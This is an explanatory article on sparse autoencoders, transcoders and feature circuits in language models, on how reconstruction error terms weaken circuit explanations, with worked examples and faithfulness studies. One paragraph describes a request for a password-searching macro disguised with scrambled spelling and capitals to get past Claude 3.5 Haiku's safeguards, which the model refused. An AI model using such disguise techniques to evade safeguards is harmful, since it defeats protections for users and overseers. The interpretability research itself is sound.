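# How errors in sparse autoencoders limit circuit explanations of language models

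## What are sparse autoencoders and feature circuits?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with its strength on a given input, is a feature. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by breaking down their computations, look for features that a person can name, such as "plural noun" or "Polish surname". They then trace how these features affect one another and the model's output, and the resulting causal diagram is called a feature circuit. The SAE's sum never matches the original activity exactly, and the remainder still affects the rest of the model.

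### Why not use neurons?

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write the two steps of a layer as

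x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The vector at any layer is the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

Inside an MLP, a matrix multiplies the input, a nonlinear function acts on each of the resulting numbers, and a second matrix produces the output. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Most neurons are poor units for an explanation, even though they look like natural ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A researcher learns very little from knowing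 that such a "polysemantic" neuron fired.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

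When features are packed this tightly, one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. The effect stays small as long as few features are active together, so tight packing depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, researchers should look for more directions than there are dimensions, with only a few in use on any input.

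### Encoder, threshold, decoder

An SAE carries out that search. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, define it by two equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

For each feature, the encoder W_enc computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and b_enc adds a constant, which gives the feature's pre-activation. The function σ leaves the pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold that the SAE has learned for that feature, and sets it to zero if it is below. The decoder then multiplies each nonzero value by its feature's direction, sums the results and adds a constant vector b_dec to produce the reconstruction x̂.

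Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where the first term is the squared length of whatever the reconstruction misses, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the price of each one. Other designs penalise the sum of the feature values instead, or keep a fixed number of the largest. No design uses labels. A feature gets its name afterwards, when a person or another language model reads the passages on which it fires and finds (or fails to find) a pattern.

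An SAE's full set of features is called its dictionary. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, each dictionary has roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features for activations of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, and 50 or 100 features are active at once.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as

x = x̂ + ε

where x̂ is the sum of the active features (plus the constant) and ε is the error term. The equation holds exactly, however bad the SAE is, because ε is by definition whatever x̂ leaves out. It is a vector as long as x itself, and it comes with no list of active features and no names.

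### A worked example

In a small example, each activation consists of two numbers, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the constants are zero, and every feature has a threshold of 2.5. The results for three activations are as follows.

| x | Pre-activations | x̂ | ε | Squared length of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
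| (4, 2) | 4, 2, −4 | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | 4 |
| (0, 3) | 0, 3, −2.4 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−4, −5) | −4, −5, 6.4 | (−3.84, −5.12) | (−0.16, 0.12) | 0.04 |

Two numbers summarise how the SAE did. L0 is the average number of active features, here exactly 1. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the error with the spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

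An SAE that always output the mean would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect one would have an FVU of 0. The mean here is (0, 0), the squared lengths of the activations add up to 20 + 9 + 41 = 70, and the squared errors add up to 4.04. The FVU is 4.04 ÷ 70, or about 0.058.

The dictionary's second feature has the right direction to represent the part of (4, 2) that was lost, but its pre-activation of 2 is below the threshold, so it doesn't fire. The error for (−4, −5) instead occurs because the one feature that fires points in slightly the wrong direction.

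Lowering the second feature's threshold to 1.5 eliminates the error on (4, 2). FVU drops to about 0.0006 and L0 rises to 4/3. The change removes 4 units of squared error but adds one active feature, so it lowers the training loss only if λ is below 4. Some of the error in an SAE therefore remains because removing it would increase the loss.

### The trade-off at full size

Real dictionaries have a worse version of this trade-off between sparsity and error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) lists results for two SAEs with about 16,000 features each at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. One has an FVU of 0.226 at an L0 of 38, and the other has an FVU of 0.186 at an L0 of 76. Doubling the number of active features removed less than a fifth of the error. Adding more could reduce the error further, but a sum of thousands of active features is hardly easier to read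 than the activation it replaces.

Widening the dictionary can also improve reconstruction without raising L0, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope*, the predecessor of the Gemma 3 collection. However, some of the extra width seems to go into splitting existing features into narrower ones, and wider SAEs take more computing power to train. The Gemma Scope collection took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

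FVU can also be misleading because it weights every direction by its variance, and in some models a single direction has nearly all of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. Almost all of that variance lay along one direction, which the SAEs reconstructed nearly perfectly, but they left 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained.

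FVU also doesn't measure how the error affects the model's predictions. To measure that, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and record how much worse it predicts the next token. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar FVUs for SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but substituting the residual-stream reconstructions worsened predictions the most. They guess that this is because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers pass on, while a single layer's output is a small addition to it. The two measures also diverged in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where a higher L0 in Qwen3-1.7B barely changed the explained variance but generally brought the model's predictions closer to the original ones.

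### Transcoders

An SAE identifies the features present in an activation at one point in a model. SAEs before and after an MLP can show which features are present at each point, but not how the MLP computes the later features from the earlier ones. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames is active before the MLP and seems to cause another feature after it. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that one input is not enough to tell whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish surname feature always has it. The two features are connected through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

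A transcoder models the computation instead. It has the same parts as an SAE (encoder, sparse features, decoder), but its input is what goes into the MLP and its target is what comes out. The loss compares the transcoder's output with MLP(x) where an SAE's loss compares it with x. Once transcoder features stand in for the MLP's neurons, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is a simple product:

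(activity of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

Only the activity depends on the input. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection between the two features on every prompt. A transcoder also has an error term, ε, which in this case is the part of the MLP's output that the features don't predict, so it represents computation that they leave out.

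In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that this design greatly simplifies the circuits.

### Circuits

Any model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are pieces of its computation and whose edges are the effects of one piece on another. A circuit is the part of that graph responsible for most of what the model does in a particular case. Older circuits used attention heads or neurons as nodes, while feature circuits use features at particular token positions. Marks and colleagues also include the error terms as nodes, called error nodes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that people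 who present a circuit do not usually claim that it is the smallest one that would suffice.

The "particular case" can be a task or a single prompt. Marks and colleagues studied verb agreement across a relative clause, among other tasks, in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". Their circuit has 86 nodes and two routes. Features that respond to the main subject's grammatical number directly promote matching verb forms, while features that respond to the clause boundary help carry that number to the end of the clause. Ameisen and colleagues instead make an attribution graph for each prompt, which shows the linear effects between features, errors, input tokens and outputs.

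### Patching and ablation

To find out whether a node belongs in a circuit, researchers change its value and watch the output. Activation patching takes the new value from a run on a different prompt. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The researcher first runs the model on "The teachers" and saves the value of some node, say a feature for plural nouns. The researcher then runs the model on "The teacher", replacing that node's value with the saved one and recomputing everything after it. Suppose that without the patch the model gives "is" a probability of 20% and "are" 2%, so m is −2.3. If the patch changes these to 10% and 5%, m rises to −0.7. This shift of 1.6 towards the plural is the node's indirect effect. Because the prompts differ only in number, the test doesn't pick out nodes that respond only to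 the sentence being in English or about schools.

Each layer has tens of thousands of features, so patching them one at a time takes too long. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate most effects from gradients. The simplest version multiplies the slope of m at a node by the change in the node's value.

The direction of the copying affects which nodes look relevant. If two nodes can each keep the verb singular without the other, overwriting either one with its value from "The teachers" changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Copying in the other direction, from "The teacher" into a run on "The teachers", would reveal both, since either is enough to restore the singular verb. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the first experiment tests what is necessary for the behaviour, while the second tests what is sufficient.

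Mean ablation replaces a node's value with its average over a dataset, so it needs no second prompt. If the plural feature has the value 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", its average over the pair is 2. Setting it to 2 on both prompts removes the feature's information about whether the noun is singular or plural. Setting it to 0 would be a worse test, because 0 is its value for a singular noun. Researchers also mean-ablate everything outside a circuit at once and measure how much of the task performance remains, which is called faithfulness.

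These methods work on error terms as well as features. A researcher can save the error term ε from the run on "The teachers" and write it into the run on "The teacher". If the verb changes, the error term contained information about grammatical number that no feature in the dictionary had captured. In that case, edges between features show only part of what causes a later feature to activate, which raises the question of how much the earlier features contribute.

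## How does unexplained activity upstream limit the account of what follows?

An edge in a feature circuit gives the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one. But the later feature depends on the whole activation, so part of its input comes from the error term. Even a small error can have a large effect on the later feature if it points in the direction that feature responds to. These unexplained contributions add up as a researcher traces the circuit back towards the input.

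### Splitting a feature's input

Suppose a later feature has encoder direction w and constant b. Its pre-activation on an activation x is h = w·x + b, and substituting x = x̂ + ε gives

h = w·x̂ + w·ε + b

The first term is a sum of contributions, one from each active earlier feature, while the second is a single number that is not broken down by feature. The same split works across layers and token positions if the researcher holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed, because everything between the two features is then linear.

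Most later features read from many dictionaries. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write the residual stream of GPT-2 Small as a position vector plus the features and the error term of every earlier dictionary. Each of those error terms contributes separately to h. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses an SAE after each of a model's 26 layers, so every token position has 26 error terms.

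In an example from Ge and colleagues, the prompt mentions "WebM" twice, and a feature active on the second "Web" promotes "M" as the next token. A single earlier feature for the letter "M" supplies 35.0% of this feature's activity, and seven related features supply another 33.0%. The remaining 32% comes from everything else, including errors.

### How large can the error's part be?

For any two vectors,

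|w·ε| ≤ ‖w‖‖ε‖

and the two sides are equal when w and ε lie along the same line. Take an activation with ‖x‖ = 10, a later feature with ‖w‖ = 1 and an FVU of 0.1, measured here for one activation as ‖ε‖² ÷ ‖x‖². Then ‖ε‖² is 10 and ‖ε‖ is about 3.16. The error has a tenth of the activation's squared length but almost a third of its length, and the length is what limits the dot product.

In the worst case, w points along ε and at right angles to x̂. The later feature then receives 3.16 from the error and nothing from the earlier features, even though those features account for 90% of the activation's squared length. A low FVU limits the size of the error's contribution but not its share of the input.

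An error in a random direction would matter far less. With activations of 2,048 numbers, the typical size of w·ε would be about 3.16 ÷ √2048, or 0.07. But there is little reason to expect the direction to be random. The error term contains whatever the model wrote that is not captured by the dictionary, and later layers may well use some of it. Two errors of the same length can therefore differ a lot in what they remove.

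### When the error decides whether a feature fires

Suppose the later feature has a threshold of 2.5 and no constant. The earlier features contribute w·x̂ = 2.0 and the error contributes w·ε = 1.0, well below its maximum of 3.16. The total of 3.0 exceeds the threshold, so the feature fires. Without the error, the total would be 2.0 and the feature would stay off.

The earlier features supply two thirds of the input, but neither they nor the error alone is enough to make the later feature fire. Dividing up the input from the unaltered run gives the earlier features two thirds of the credit, but removing the error and running the model again drops the later feature's value from 3 to 0. Ge and colleagues prefer to add up contributions because this needs no intervention, so other parts of the model can't compensate for a missing piece. But the sum doesn't show how close the feature was to its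 threshold.

The total exceeds the threshold by 0.5, so this feature is guaranteed to fire without the error only if ‖ε‖ is below 0.5, which means an FVU below 0.0025 (0.25%). The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M left 1–15% of the variance unexplained. Many features would still fire if an error of that size were removed, but we can't tell which ones from the FVU alone.

An error can also keep a feature off. If the earlier features supply 3.0 and the error supplies −1.0, the total is 2.0 and the feature doesn't fire, although the earlier features alone would have activated it. An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so it would omit this one, even if its inactivity helps explain the output. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain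 why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were off, and an error term could be part of the reason.

### What survives a chain of steps

Most circuits have several steps, and errors enter at each one. Suppose features supply a share c of every node's input and errors supply the rest. One step back from the output, features account for a share c of the output. Each of those features also gets only a share c of its input from other features, so the explained share is c² two steps back and cⁿ after n steps.

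| Share from features at each step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

When c is 0.9, errors one step back from the output account for 0.1 of the total, errors two steps back for 0.09, and errors three steps back for 0.081, so the errors closest to the output account for the largest share.

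The rule assumes that shares have no signs. Ameisen and colleagues remove the signs when they measure influence. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the inputs of every node to sum to 1, and multiply the edges along a path. If the signs are kept, shares can exceed 100%. Ge and colleagues traced a feature that fires inside square brackets and found that, just after an inner bracket had closed, an opening-bracket feature supplied 314.2% of the traced feature's activity. A closing-bracket feature cancelled much of that.

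The share of a later feature's input that comes from other features can change considerably depending on whether contributions are added with their signs or as absolute values. Suppose two features contribute +6 and −4 to a later feature and an error contributes +1. With signs, the total is 3, of which the features supply 2, or 67%. In absolute values, the features supply 10 of 11, or 91%.

The rule also assumes the same share at every step, so using the average share overestimates how much of the chain is explained when the shares vary. Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.3 leave 0.24 of the chain explained, while five steps at their average of 0.82 would leave 0.37. The product of the shares is never more than it would be if every step had the average share, so one badly explained step lowers it more than the average suggests.

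Finally, the rule assumes that errors don't cancel. If two error terms contribute +1 and −1 to the same feature, their combined effect is zero, but the unsigned count includes both as unexplained input, so cⁿ overstates the loss. The rule can also understate the loss because it ignores thresholds. In the earlier example, it would attribute two thirds of the activation to the features, although they could not have produced that activation without the error.

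### How one missing feature breaks a trace

The decay rule describes a gradual loss, but a trace can also stop abruptly. Suppose feature A activates B, and B activates C, but the dictionary has no feature for B. B's activity is then part of an error term. A researcher tracing back from C reaches an error node, which has no incoming edges in an attribution graph. The graph therefore omits both B and all of A's influence through B, even though the dictionary represents A well.

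Upstream errors are especially likely to disrupt long chains of similar features. Using a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Every feature in the path was about Copenhagen, and each boosted the next. If one of the transcoders had lacked a Copenhagen feature, the graph would have lost whatever reached the later features through that layer. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this risk because a single early feature can write to all the later layers. Here, it replaced the whole path with features in layer 1.

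In one of their examples, the prompt asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refuses. Refusal features are active at the start of its answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a researcher can't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. Ameisen and colleagues note that the prompt is very unlike typical text, so large errors may not be surprising. But prompts written to get around a model's safeguards often look unusual, and they are among those a researcher would most want to explain.

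### Error nodes with and without inputs

An error term has causes in the original model, since it depends on x and x depends on everything before it. The method used to build a graph determines whether the graph shows those causes.

Marks and colleagues give error nodes incoming edges. They estimate the weight of an edge from an earlier node u to an error term ε as

(slope of m with respect to ε) × (slope of ε with respect to u) × (change in u between the two prompts)

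where m is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. Because ε is a vector, the obvious calculation takes one backward pass through the network for each of its numbers. Marks and colleagues multiply by the first slope before they differentiate, which reduces the vector to one number and the work to a single pass.

A trace can go from a plural-noun feature through an error node to a verb feature. Such a trace shows that the noun mattered and roughly how much, but not what the model computed between the two features.

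Attribution graphs treat each error as a fixed quantity. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features and add back whatever the features missed on a given prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies this method to the Qwen-3 models, and its graphs start from errors as well as input tokens. Ge and colleagues call errors "uninterpretable leaf nodes" and remove them before looking for a circuit.

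This makes the edges exact as long as attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed, whereas Marks and colleagues' edges are linear estimates. A transcoder's error depends on earlier features through the MLP's neurons, so giving the error incoming edges would bring back the nonlinearity that the transcoder was meant to avoid.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how much of an SAE's error earlier features could explain at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It used linear regression to predict the error from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. These explained at most about 10% of the error. An edge computed for one prompt could capture more than a regression over a whole dataset, because the slope can differ from prompt to prompt. Even so, the result suggests that if error nodes did have inputs, simple links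 from known features would explain only a small part of the error.

### Missing features, encoder errors and wrong features

An error node doesn't show why the reconstruction failed. The dictionary may lack a necessary direction, as with B, or the encoder may give an existing feature the wrong value, as when the feature's pre-activation falls just below its threshold. These failures look the same in a graph, but fixing the first requires adding a direction to the dictionary, while fixing the second requires a better way of choosing feature values.

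Keeping the dictionary but replacing the encoder can show how much of the error comes from the encoder. Engels and colleagues did this with gradient pursuit, which builds a reconstruction of each activation step by step from the existing directions. They allowed it as many active features as the original encoder used. On SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this reduced FVU by only 3–5%. Gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best combination of features, so the encoder may be responsible for somewhat more of the error, but most of it seems to have other causes.

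Some encoder errors are systematic. If training penalises the sum of the feature values, the values come out too small, because lowering each one slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a related effect from superposition, in which a feature's value shrinks as its overlap with other features grows. In severe cases the feature disappears and looks just like a missing one.

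Shrinkage can also cause a large loss of influence over several steps even when the FVU is low. If a dictionary has all the right directions but every reconstruction is exactly 0.9x, the error is 0.1x and the FVU is only 0.01. A tenth of every later feature's input then comes from the error, and if all the contributions are positive, only 59% of the influence remains after five steps. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. Not all of that difference is shrinkage, because a reconstruction that leaves something out is usually shorter too.

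A wrong feature is harder to detect because it may leave no error. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates once the dictionary has a separate feature for dates.

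Because training rewards using fewer active features, an SAE may merge separate directions into one feature. Suppose the model represents a date as the sum of a "number" direction and a "date" direction. An SAE can reconstruct this equally well with two features or with one whose direction is the sum of both, but the second option needs one fewer active feature. A circuit built from it would show no number feature on dates, even if later layers were reading the number direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out a similar problem with features that always occur together, which reconstruction alone can't separate.

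Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features in larger transcoders seemed to be even narrower, so adding features to reduce the error can make this problem worse.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a separate feature for each. A circuit made of such features would have no error nodes and no broken chains, but its edges would show only that one activation had followed another.

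## What happens to a circuit when its error terms are removed?

Adding up contributions shows how much of a feature's input came from errors, but not whether the model's performance depended on them. To test this, researchers remove the error terms, run the model again and measure how well it does the task. On verb agreement, removing the errors from the residual stream ruins performance, even though they account for a small share of the variance. Removing a few important features also ruins performance.

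### Building a sparse feature circuit

Most of these experiments use the method of Marks and colleagues, who train separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of a model. Each feature and error term from these SAEs is a separate node.

They then estimate each node's indirect effect on m, the model's preference for one verb form over the other, across many pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The simplest estimate uses the slope of m at the node's original value, which can be misleading.

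Suppose a node's value v goes from 1 to 5, and m depends on it through max(0, v − 2.5). The true effect is 2.5, but the slope at v = 1 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Integrated gradients remove most of this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points from 5 down to 1.4, the slope is 1 at seven points and 0 at the other three, which gives an estimate of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Marks and colleagues found that the single slope worked well for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients.

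The method averages each node's effect over all the pairs and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Edges have their own threshold. The residual stream at one layer affects the next layer's residual stream both directly and through the attention and MLP nodes in between, so the method subtracts the indirect effect from the direct edge to avoid counting it twice.

Error terms go through the same selection as features, so one with a large enough effect becomes part of the circuit.

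### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues mean-ablate every node outside it and measure m again, with higher values meaning a stronger preference for the correct verb. They compare the result with two reference points, the full model M and an "empty circuit" ∅ in which every node is mean-ablated:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Each m is an average over the dataset. If the full model scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.2 and the circuit 2.3, faithfulness is (2.3 − 0.2) ÷ (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.75. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with no information about the particular prompt.

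To measure circuit completeness, the researcher does the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else alone, then applies the same formula. If m falls to 0.48, the score is 0.28 ÷ 2.8 = 0.1. The ideal score is 0, because any remaining performance must come from parts of the model that the circuit left out.

Neither score has to lie between 0 and 1. Some nodes make the wrong verb more likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a sparse feature circuit in Pythia-70M with a faithfulness of 3.48. Lowering the threshold added nodes and brought the scores slowly and unevenly towards 1. A circuit can therefore score close to 1 because it leaves out helpful and harmful nodes in roughly equal measure.

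### Verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues built circuits for four kinds of sentence, from simple ones ("The parents") to those with a clause or phrase between the subject and the verb, and tested them on sentences they hadn't used to find the circuits. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. When the nodes were neurons, it took around 1,500 to explain half of that performance, though *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later found much smaller neuron circuits.

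The comparison is biased towards feature circuits, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without errors. When they removed all the error nodes in the residual stream, performance collapsed, and adding more features couldn't fully restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP errors reduced performance less. *RelP* (2025), which introduces a different way of estimating indirect effects, found the same pattern.

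The size of the errors doesn't explain the difference. On average, the attention SAEs left slightly more variance unexplained than the residual-stream SAEs. But replacing the original activations with their SAE reconstructions raised the model's next-token loss by 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream, depending on the layer, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs and 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs.

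A likelier explanation, which Lieberum and colleagues suggested for the Gemma SAEs, is that the residual stream carries everything earlier layers pass on. If a researcher removes the residual stream's SAE errors at every layer, information can reach the output only if the features capture it at each layer.

These scores also leave out the earliest layers. Early nodes tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences contained different words from the ones used to find the circuits. Marks and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards and left the earlier layers intact. That is reasonable for comparing circuits, but the scores don't measure whether features explain how the model processes words before layer 2.

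The circuits that people can read are also much less faithful than the best ones. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold for the 86-node relative-clause circuit described earlier, to keep the number of nodes to label manageable. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, even with its error nodes included. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, two circuits for ambiguous sentences in a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23. Such low scores are only partly due to error terms, because a high threshold also excludes many features with small effects.

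### How can both the features and the errors be necessary?

In the completeness test, Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance on verb agreement by ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits, even though they left every error term in place. The model also fails without the error terms.

The threshold example shows how this can happen, because the later feature fired only when it received input from both the earlier features and the error. The same can be true of a whole circuit. Its performance then can't be meaningfully divided into a share due to features and a share due to errors, because removing either one eliminates nearly all of the performance, and the two shares would add up to almost 200%.

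A good completeness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains the behaviour. It shows that the model needs the circuit's features, but those features may not be able to do the task without the error terms. A paper that reported only this test could make such a circuit look almost complete.

The circuit might collapse without the errors because they carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural, or because the later layers work badly when part of their usual input is missing. The second explanation is probably incomplete, since some error nodes have large indirect effects, which they couldn't have if they were the same for singular and plural subjects.

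The errors seem to have mattered much less in another experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. In the biographies used for training, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier mostly learned gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9%.

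Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 features for this classifier and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The match with profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, where 50% would mean no relationship. When they then retrained the classifier on the original biographies, in which gender predicted the answer perfectly, the match with gender was still only 52.0%. The ablation did not change the error terms, so if they had contained a strong gender signal, retraining would probably have picked it up again.

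### Faithfulness on individual prompts

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of removing errors. It came out of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and its results are described as preliminary. The work used the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The task was subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next word should be a plural verb such as "go".

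They first repeated the removal test and again found that residual-stream errors mattered far more than attention and MLP errors. They then looked at individual prompts. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but many prompts scored far below 0 or far above 1. On most of these prompts, the full model barely preferred either verb, so the denominator m(M) − m(∅) was close to zero and dividing by it produced extreme scores.

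Suppose that on nine prompts the full model scores 5, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3, so faithfulness is 0.6 on each. On a tenth prompt the scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 1.2, so faithfulness is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. The mean of the ten ratios is 1.34, but averaging the scores before dividing gives 0.62. Marks and colleagues average the scores first, so their formula is less sensitive to prompts like the tenth. Kutsyk and colleagues do not claim that the original results were inflated.

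They dealt with the outliers by keeping only prompts on which the full model clearly preferred the right verb (m above 4). This left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts, and the same circuit's mean faithfulness fell to 0.526. Some of the fall may be due to the change of sample, since the filter also removed many prompts that weren't outliers.

Even the corrected average of 0.526 is misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the other half.

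### Restoring features after removing errors

Most of the important errors in this task were at the last token, "hate" in the example. In a circuit that Marks and colleagues published for the same model, a long run of error nodes at this token came before a "plural subject" feature in layer 18. Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the model computed this feature over several layers and that the errors were intermediate steps.

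One hypothesis is that the errors matter only because the "plural subject" feature depends on them. To test this, researchers mean-ablated the residual-stream errors at the last token in every layer except the final two, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then restored chosen features to their values in the intact run. If the errors were needed only for the "plural subject" feature, restoring it would have brought performance back.

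Restoring that one feature wasn't enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the variant of the experiment. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 alone did little. Much of the errors' effect on the verb therefore seems to pass through a fairly small group of features that the SAEs found.

The restored values came from a run that still included the errors, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have computed these features without the errors. The result suggests that a circuit could correctly show how the features in layers 18 and 19 lead to the verb while explaining little about how the model computed those features.

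Kutsyk and colleagues also point out that a recovery doesn't prove their hypothesis. Errors could influence the verb along a second route that bypasses the restored features, perhaps through information that no SAE captured. The restored route might be strong enough to make up for the loss of the second. The final two layers seem to work differently from the rest. In the published circuit, an error node in layer 24 was the only one whose effect went against the correct verb.

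They then tried to find which layers' errors mattered most. Ablating the errors in a few adjacent layers did little before layer 10, where faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1. Ablating the errors in eight layers at once did much more damage, and the worst range, layers 11 to 18, reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. Ablating features over eight layers was less harmful, even when those features had a larger total estimated effect than the errors. However, the results were noisy, and the early and middle layers had few important features at this token to compare with the errors.

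When a researcher ablates one part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate, so the drop in performance is smaller than the ablated part's normal contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports this self-repair even when single attention heads are ablated on ordinary training text, though it is incomplete and noisy. The small effect of removing errors from a few early layers could therefore mean that those errors do little, or that later layers compensated for their removal.

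### What counts as removing an error?

A faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the ablated nodes. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested this on several published circuits made of attention heads, which have no error terms. The best known, in GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that appeared only once. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

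Small changes to the test changed this score substantially. The original test ablated nodes outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which matches how the circuit's discoverers had described it, the median score was well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, rather than with averages, lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Calculating a ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher score than averaging before taking the ratio, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

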